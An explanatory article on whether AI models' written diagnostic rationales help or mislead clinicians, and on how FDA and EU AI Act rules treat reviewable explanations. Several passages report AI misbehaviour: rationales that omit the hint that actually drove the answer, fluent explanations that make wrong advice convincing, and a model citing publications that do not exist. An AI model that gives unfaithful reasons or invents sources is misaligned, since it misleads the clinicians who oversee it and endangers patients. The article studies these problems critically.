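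The researchers expressed the general pattern in odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio shows how much something multiplies those odds. Higher rationale quality multiplied the odds of rejecting a right suggestion by 0.79 and the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. Suppose a reader of weaker rationales accepts 80% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones. Applying the two ratios gives:

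| | Weaker rationales | Better rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 80% | 84% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 40% | 53% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 30 points |

Only the starting percentages are invented, and the changes in odds don't depend on them. Better rationales raised the odds that readers would accept a right suggestion by about 27% (1/0.79) and the odds that they would accept a wrong one by 71%. So a hospital that improved only its model's rationales could make readers more likely to accept the remaining errors.

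Expertise had the opposite effect, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 0.54. In the example, this would lower the 53% to 38%, slightly below the starting figure. Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but this effect was smaller (an odds ratio of 0.80).

In the Seoul study, the odds of what the researchers called adequate interaction were almost four times as high when the model was confident. This result doesn't justify trusting confident models in general. The study combined a good model with a very poor one, which may have made the confidence score unusually informative. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that several leading commercial models made many highly confident misdiagnoses.

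### What an expert's description adds

The two models in Seoul also received different information. GPT-5, the accurate one, read radiologists' written descriptions of the images, while GPT-4o saw the images themselves. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%, but GPT-5 is also more capable than GPT-4o, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the descriptions contributed.

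The radiologists' written descriptions plausibly contributed a lot. In the mucormycosis case, the rationale relied on a "reverse halo sign", a hazy patch of lung with a denser ring around it. A radiologist who recognises this sign and writes it down has already done some of the diagnostic work. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a brain-scan experiment by Schramm and colleagues that suggests the same. Four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents and four residents from neurology and neurosurgery each described 40 scans for a model. More experienced readers got more accurate answers from the model, but those answers improved their own accuracy less.

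Less experienced readers gain most from good advice but are least able to give the model the information it needs to produce it. Agreement between a doctor and a model also shows less when the model relies on the doctor's description. If a radiologist describes Mrs Brandt's X-ray as "consolidation in the right lower lobe" and the model answers pneumonia, the model hasn't confirmed that there is any consolidation.

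### A correct explanation for wrong advice

An earlier experiment helps explain why better rationales can do harm. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

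Three radiologists scored how much of each explanation was factually correct. This is a separate question from whether the advice was right. An AI can wrongly suggest bleeding in the lungs and accurately describe the hazy areas that led to the suggestion, or it can correctly suggest pneumonia and describe a shadow on the wrong side. There are four combinations:

| | Mostly correct explanation | Mostly incorrect explanation |
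|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing: readers accept good advice | Confusing: readers may reject good advice |
| Wrong advice | Misleading: readers may accept bad advice | Revealing: readers may notice the error |

Explanations generally helped in the convincing and revealing cases and harmed in the other two. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, readers were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. So removing factual errors isn't enough to protect readers. If Mrs Brandt's model wrongly diagnoses worsening heart failure, a program that corrects a mistake about her ankles in the explanation could remove the one detail that would have made her doctor suspicious.

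Text alone was the riskiest format when the advice was wrong, with readers 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. In the convincing and revealing cases, the combination worked best, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. If the text reads "opacity at the left base" but the heat map highlights the right shoulder, the mismatch gives the reader a reason to doubt the advice.

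Readers still preferred text, ranking it first on average. They estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier. The text came from a small model trained on extracts from radiology reports. A current language model would write more fluently, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be today, but greater fluency seems unlikely to make readers more sceptical.

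### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Written explanations helped radiologists in one experiment and made laypeople more likely to accept errors in another. Part of the difference comes from what readers already knew. A radiologist can compare an explanation with thousands of images she has seen, but a layperson who reads that a mole is asymmetrical has little to compare it with. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists also did slightly better with explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% with the AI's answer alone to 82.7%. However, only 34 of them improved with explanations, and 20 did worse.

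The explanations were also written at different stages. The radiologists in Spitzer's study read step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4 had written before its diagnosis. Whenever the diagnosis was wrong, the reasoning also contained a mistake that an attentive reader could find. GPT-4V wrote its text about the moles after another system had chosen the answer, and it could support a wrong answer by selecting real features. If this difference matters, hospitals should prefer reasoning written before the answer to reasons requested afterwards. But the radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasoning as without it, so there is no direct evidence yet that they found the mistakes.

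The studies also differ in how often the advice was wrong. The AI erred on 17% of the moles, GPT-4's step-by-step answers on 20% of the radiology cases, and the weaker model in Seoul on 73% of the chest cases. An explanation that simply makes people agree more will look helpful in the first two settings and harmful in the third. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of Spitzer's groups of radiologists, so in that experiment more agreement would usually have meant more correct diagnoses. Studies that report only average accuracy are therefore of little use to a hospital unless its own model errs about as often.

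None of these experiments took place in ordinary care. Xu's physicians saw a photograph without the patient's age or history, and Spitzer's radiologists had as long as they liked. Mrs Brandt's doctor can listen to the lungs again or repeat a blood test, which they could not do, but she has less time. Kayser's participants spent 43 seconds on each X-ray with a written explanation, compared with 36 seconds without one. A doctor whose model is wrong once in 200 cases may also stop looking for errors, unlike someone who meets one every few minutes. Longer studies on wards are needed to show which of these differences matters most.

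### Whether the reader should answer first

Xu and colleagues also had half of their participants give their own answer before seeing the AI's, while the other half saw the AI's answer from the start. Seeing it from the start raised the share of physicians classed as deferential, most of all with written explanations, where the share rose by 19 points. As noted earlier, this classification is doubtful, and the order made no difference to final accuracy. Xu and colleagues nevertheless call the result clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

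Spitzer and colleagues cite research that points the opposite way. Early suggestions from diagnostic software made doctors more accurate, while suggestions that came after they had formed a hypothesis helped very little. Both results could be true, because a doctor who has already settled on pneumonia is less likely to be swayed by any advice, right or wrong.

Zewe reports a compromise from the researchers, in which the user commits to a diagnosis before the system suggests other conditions. Mrs Brandt's doctor would write "pneumonia", and the model would then suggest heart failure. The doctor still makes an independent judgement, and the model can point out what she might have missed. The hospital would also have a record of her diagnosis and the model's suggestions, so it could count how often its doctors abandon right answers and how often they correct wrong ones.

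### Satisfied readers and missing sources

Hospitals often judge these systems by asking doctors whether they like them. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors' satisfaction is a good guide to the quality of an answer's sources. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put 25 real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a system designed for medical questions. They then rated answers to 25 new dilemmas without knowing whether a model or a human researcher had written each answer.

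The median rating for the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages. The physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence than with o1, even though 65% of the publications o1 cited did not exist and all of those OpenEvidence cited did. Across all the models' answers, satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the sources.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias as an explanation, but there are simpler ones. The questionnaire covered qualities such as reliability, clarity, length and whether the answer saved time, but not the sources. Physicians could hardly notice a nonexistent article unless they looked it up, and they had little reason to, because the hospital's ethics board did not allow them to use the answers in treating patients. They did show some discernment, giving the human researchers higher ratings for reliability, new information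 and clarity when they didn't know who had written an answer.

Several of the researchers work for the study's sponsor, although someone who had not collected the data did the analysis. MedINT, which collaborated on the study, sells a platform that helps clinicians verify sources, so it benefits from the conclusion that doctors are poor at checking them. Its press release, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), claims that satisfaction did not correlate with "factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness", but the paper says that the researchers did not measure clinical accuracy. They measured whether the cited works existed, whether the details were correct and whether the content was relevant. An answer's advice can be good or bad whether or not the articles it cites exist.

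The study is still a good reason not to substitute satisfaction for checking, though other experiments support this more directly. Kayser's readers preferred the format that misled them most, and Spitzer's radiologists found all three kinds of output about equally helpful although their accuracy differed.

### How trainees say they check

Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 doctors in Germany who were training as general practitioners. Fifteen of them used AI at least several times a week, mostly to get ideas about possible diagnoses. They described several ways of checking its answers:

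| Way of checking | Trainees who described it |
|---|---|
| Comparing the answer with guidelines or standard reference works | 12 |
| Judging it by their own medical knowledge | 9 |
| Looking at the sources the AI gave | 6 |
| Questioning the AI further | 6 |
| Discarding the answer if a contradiction remained | 4 |

Checking the advice against a guideline is the strongest of the common methods because the guideline, unlike the AI's answer to a follow-up question, doesn't depend on the model. Personal knowledge works well for familiar problems, but trainees often ask about things they don't know. One trainee said that to notice an error, "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge."

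Fourteen trainees said the decision was still theirs, but three admitted that an AI's answer had strongly influenced them or nearly had. One said the answers are so elaborate that "you tend to rely on it", and another said general practitioners are more tempted to accept an answer because they often work alone. The interviews rely on what trainees remember doing, so they can't show how often anyone actually opened the guideline, and people who volunteer for an interview about AI may be unusually reflective.

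Nine trainees used AI to confirm a judgement they had already made. This follows the order that Xu and colleagues recommend, but only if the trainee leaves her judgement out of the prompt. If she types "Fever and crackles, probably pneumonia?", she has given the model a hint, and its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. One trainee recognised this risk, and nine described a false sense of security, in some cases because the AI admitted a mistake only when they contradicted it. Six said they still turned to a colleague or supervisor in uncertain cases.

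## What regulators and the law ask of an explanation

Whether a doctor can check a model's advice also affects how American law treats the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a device, provided professionals can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

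### The American test

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, sets out how the agency interprets this exclusion. FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The FDA commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation", but it keeps many earlier policies, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA didn't seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

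To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

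A model that describes Mrs Brandt's X-ray is therefore a device, regardless of the quality of its explanation. But FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that uses a radiologist's written findings to propose a summary with a diagnosis, if a professional finalises the text and the software meets the other conditions. Either kind of software could produce the words "Consolidation in the right lower lobe", the first by analysing the X-ray and the second by analysing the radiologist's report.

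Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, although FDA has policies of not enforcing the rules for some of these products. A rationale that helps a product avoid regulation in Mrs Brandt's hospital would not do so if the product gave her the same advice at home.

The FDA generally treats a specific diagnosis or instruction as more than a recommendation, except when only one option is clinically appropriate, such as when the alternative diagnoses are highly improbable. Worsening heart failure was a real possibility for Mrs Brandt, so software that named only pneumonia probably wouldn't qualify for the exception. The rule favours lists of possible diagnoses, although in one experiment a list with short justifications helped radiologists less than step-by-step reasoning did.

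Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify either, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. In its guidance, FDA classes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a device, but not software that lists tests and treatments for adults with symptoms of pneumonia. FDA's reason is that it expects automation bias to increase when users have no time to consider other information.

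### What counts as the basis

The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how they developed and validated it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The description of the data should let a doctor judge whether the data represent her patients. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. The FDA also thinks it helps doctors to see how the software applied its logic to a particular patient.

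Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the worked examples, including one of a product that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The product passes because it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports any information missing from the record.

Another product suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and describes its purpose and general performance. It still fails because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which key variables influenced its recommendations. A third product ranks treatments for depression and fails partly because doctors can't read the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

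A product for Mrs Brandt's doctor might show her the following:

| What the doctor sees | How it relates to the basis |
|---|---|
| "Uses the admission note, laboratory results and referral letter." | Identifies the inputs |
| "No blood cultures on file." | Points out missing information |
| The name and date of a pneumonia guideline | Identifies a source |
| "Correct for 70% of patients in a study at four hospitals." | Reports validation |
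| "Pneumonia, given the fever, the raised white cell count and the crackles." | Gives reasons, which may not be the ones that led to the recommendation |

### Whether a model's own rationale would pass

The FDA lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe, but the guidance doesn't discuss rationales written by language models. Applying the test to them therefore requires interpretation, especially of the word "basis".

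In the earlier case, "?pneumonia" determined the model's answer, but the rationale cited only clinical findings. Mrs Brandt's doctor can review the basis for the recommendation if "basis" means whatever supports it, but not if it means whatever led the software to make it, because the rationale omits that. The two are the same for a program that matches patients to a guideline, because the program applies the criteria it displays. The hint tests showed that they can differ for a language model.

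Some of FDA's wording favours the stricter interpretation. FDA refers to the inputs "used to generate" recommendations, and it objects to the mammogram software partly because doctors can't identify the variables that influenced it. The law's purpose gives some support to the looser interpretation. Congress wanted doctors to rely on their own judgement, and a doctor who has confirmed the crackles and weighed them herself is doing so, regardless of where the model got its answer. But if she doesn't know that the model is repeating the letter, she may count its answer as a second opinion. It therefore seems best to require both, so that doctors can check the supporting facts and learn what influenced the software.

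Even a faithful rationale would not be enough, because the doctor also needs to know how often the software is right and whom the developer tested it on. A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model may struggle to describe the training data in a way that helps her, but it could at least report tests on patients like Mrs Brandt.

Identifying the inputs is also difficult. If the model read the whole record, citing the whole record would be accurate but not very useful. If the model lists only some inputs, it may leave out the letter. A developer could instead run an ablation test on each document and show the doctor which removals changed the recommendation, although redundancy would limit this test too.

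FDA would also keep its focus on software that proposes a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's findings if the software's information can't be traced to well-understood and accepted sources. A model that answers from its training alone would have trouble meeting that standard, while one that retrieves a current guideline and quotes the relevant passage has a better case.

The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product could meet it even if busy doctors rarely reviewed anything. The FDA says developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design works. These tests should include wrong recommendations, because in some experiments better rationales made readers more likely to accept errors.

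Software that fails the test is regulated as a device, and its developer may have to satisfy FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. A reviewable explanation partly takes the place of that scrutiny. If a product escaped regulation because of a rationale that was merely plausible, Mrs Brandt would have neither the regulator's check nor a properly informed check by her doctor. The health secretary can still bring excluded software back under the device rules, after notice and a period for comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

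For software that already counts as a medical device, regulators focus more on performance than on reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes transparency principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024. These non-binding principles call for information about a system's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and about the algorithm where appropriate.

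### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes many medical devices that use AI as high-risk whether or not they provide explanations, so developers can't use explanations to avoid regulation in the same way. A tool that only drafts notes and isn't a medical device would probably fall outside this class.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's performance and limitations, logging and human oversight. Article 13 does not require written reasons. A hospital could interpret "pneumonia, 82%" correctly if the instructions stated how often such answers are right. But any rationales the system writes are also part of its output, so the provider should arguably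 tell doctors in the instructions whether anyone has tested that the stated reasons influence the answer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard it when necessary and remain aware of automation bias. A fluent rationale could help people interpret the output but make it harder to disregard, so a provider would need to test how the rationale affects readers as well as whether it is accurate.

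Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer, such as a hospital, has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Giving a patient the model's rationale might not be enough, because the patient might still not know what the hospital did with the model's answer.

According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, this right doesn't apply to medical devices. This is generally true, because Article 86 covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III. However, the list includes emergency patient triage, and the amended Act provides for systems that are both regulated products and on the list. Mrs Brandt might therefore have a right to know what part an AI system played in making her wait in the emergency department, but not why another system read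 her X-ray as pneumonia. The EU's data protection law creates no general right to a technical explanation either, and its transparency duties cover only certain automated decisions.

Hospitals can't yet rely on most of these protections. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the same new dates:

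| Type of high-risk system | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear whether the postponement affects it, especially as the rules that classify systems as high-risk are also postponed.

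The duties may also be narrower when they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Products of a type and model already on the market before the cut-off date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Software built on language models may not keep that exemption for long, because the models change so often.

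Providers and deployers of AI systems must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use them, although they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A hospital could use AI literacy training to teach doctors that a model's convincing explanation may omit what produced its answer.

### The doctor who relies on the text

Whether software counts as a device does not determine whether a doctor was right to follow it. Lack and colleagues explain that the reasonable-physician legal standard, which compares a doctor with other competent doctors, also covers her use of software. They connect this with the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a doctor should understand a technology well enough to apply her own judgement. In American product liability law, however, the phrase usually refers to a manufacturer's duty to warn the doctor, who then advises the patient. A warning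 that rationales may be unfaithful would therefore matter to the legal position of both the manufacturer and the doctor.

Lack and colleagues argue that chains of thought strain the standard. A doctor who mistakes the text for the model's real reasons may believe she understands the tool when she doesn't, and the text may distract her from the evidence about her patient. This is a serious risk, but a rationale can also make it easier to judge whether she acted reasonably. If it reads "pneumonia, because she smokes" and Mrs Brandt's record contains the words "never smoked", a competent doctor had a clear opportunity to notice the error. It is much harder to blame her for missing the letter's influence if the rationale omits it and every stated fact is true.

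What counts as reasonable may also change as doctors learn more about these systems. A doctor who has never heard that a model's rationale can be unfaithful might be excused for treating it as a record of how the model worked. That excuse will weaken if warnings and training make the problem widely known.

### Signed summaries and what to keep

The FDA repeatedly describes acceptable software as producing text for a professional to review, revise and finalise. Mrs Brandt's doctor can't simply blame the model if she signs a discharge summary that leaves out the penicillin rash. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* states more generally that radiologists remain professionally accountable for their clinical judgements.

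Legal liability is a separate matter, and the same review notes that clinicians, hospitals, manufacturers and others may share it, depending on the jurisdiction and circumstances. In Mrs Brandt's case, liability could depend partly on whether the manufacturer knew that its summaries often omitted allergies, and whether the hospital gave the doctor enough time to compare the draft with the record. Lack and colleagues worry that the person overseeing an AI system is becoming little more than a "signing authority". If a hospital allows two minutes for a review that takes ten, the signature identifies who accepted the summary but isn't evidence that anyone checked it.

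The signed summary would look the same whether the model left out the rash and the doctor failed to notice, or the draft mentioned the rash and someone deleted it later. Keeping the draft would have made it easier to establish which happened.

A saved rationale would also be useful, mainly as evidence of what the doctor read before she decided. It would be much weaker evidence of why the model gave its answer. To investigate that with a hint test, the hospital would need the exact input, the instructions and the model version. The logging that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems may help, but a log of when the system ran would not be enough.
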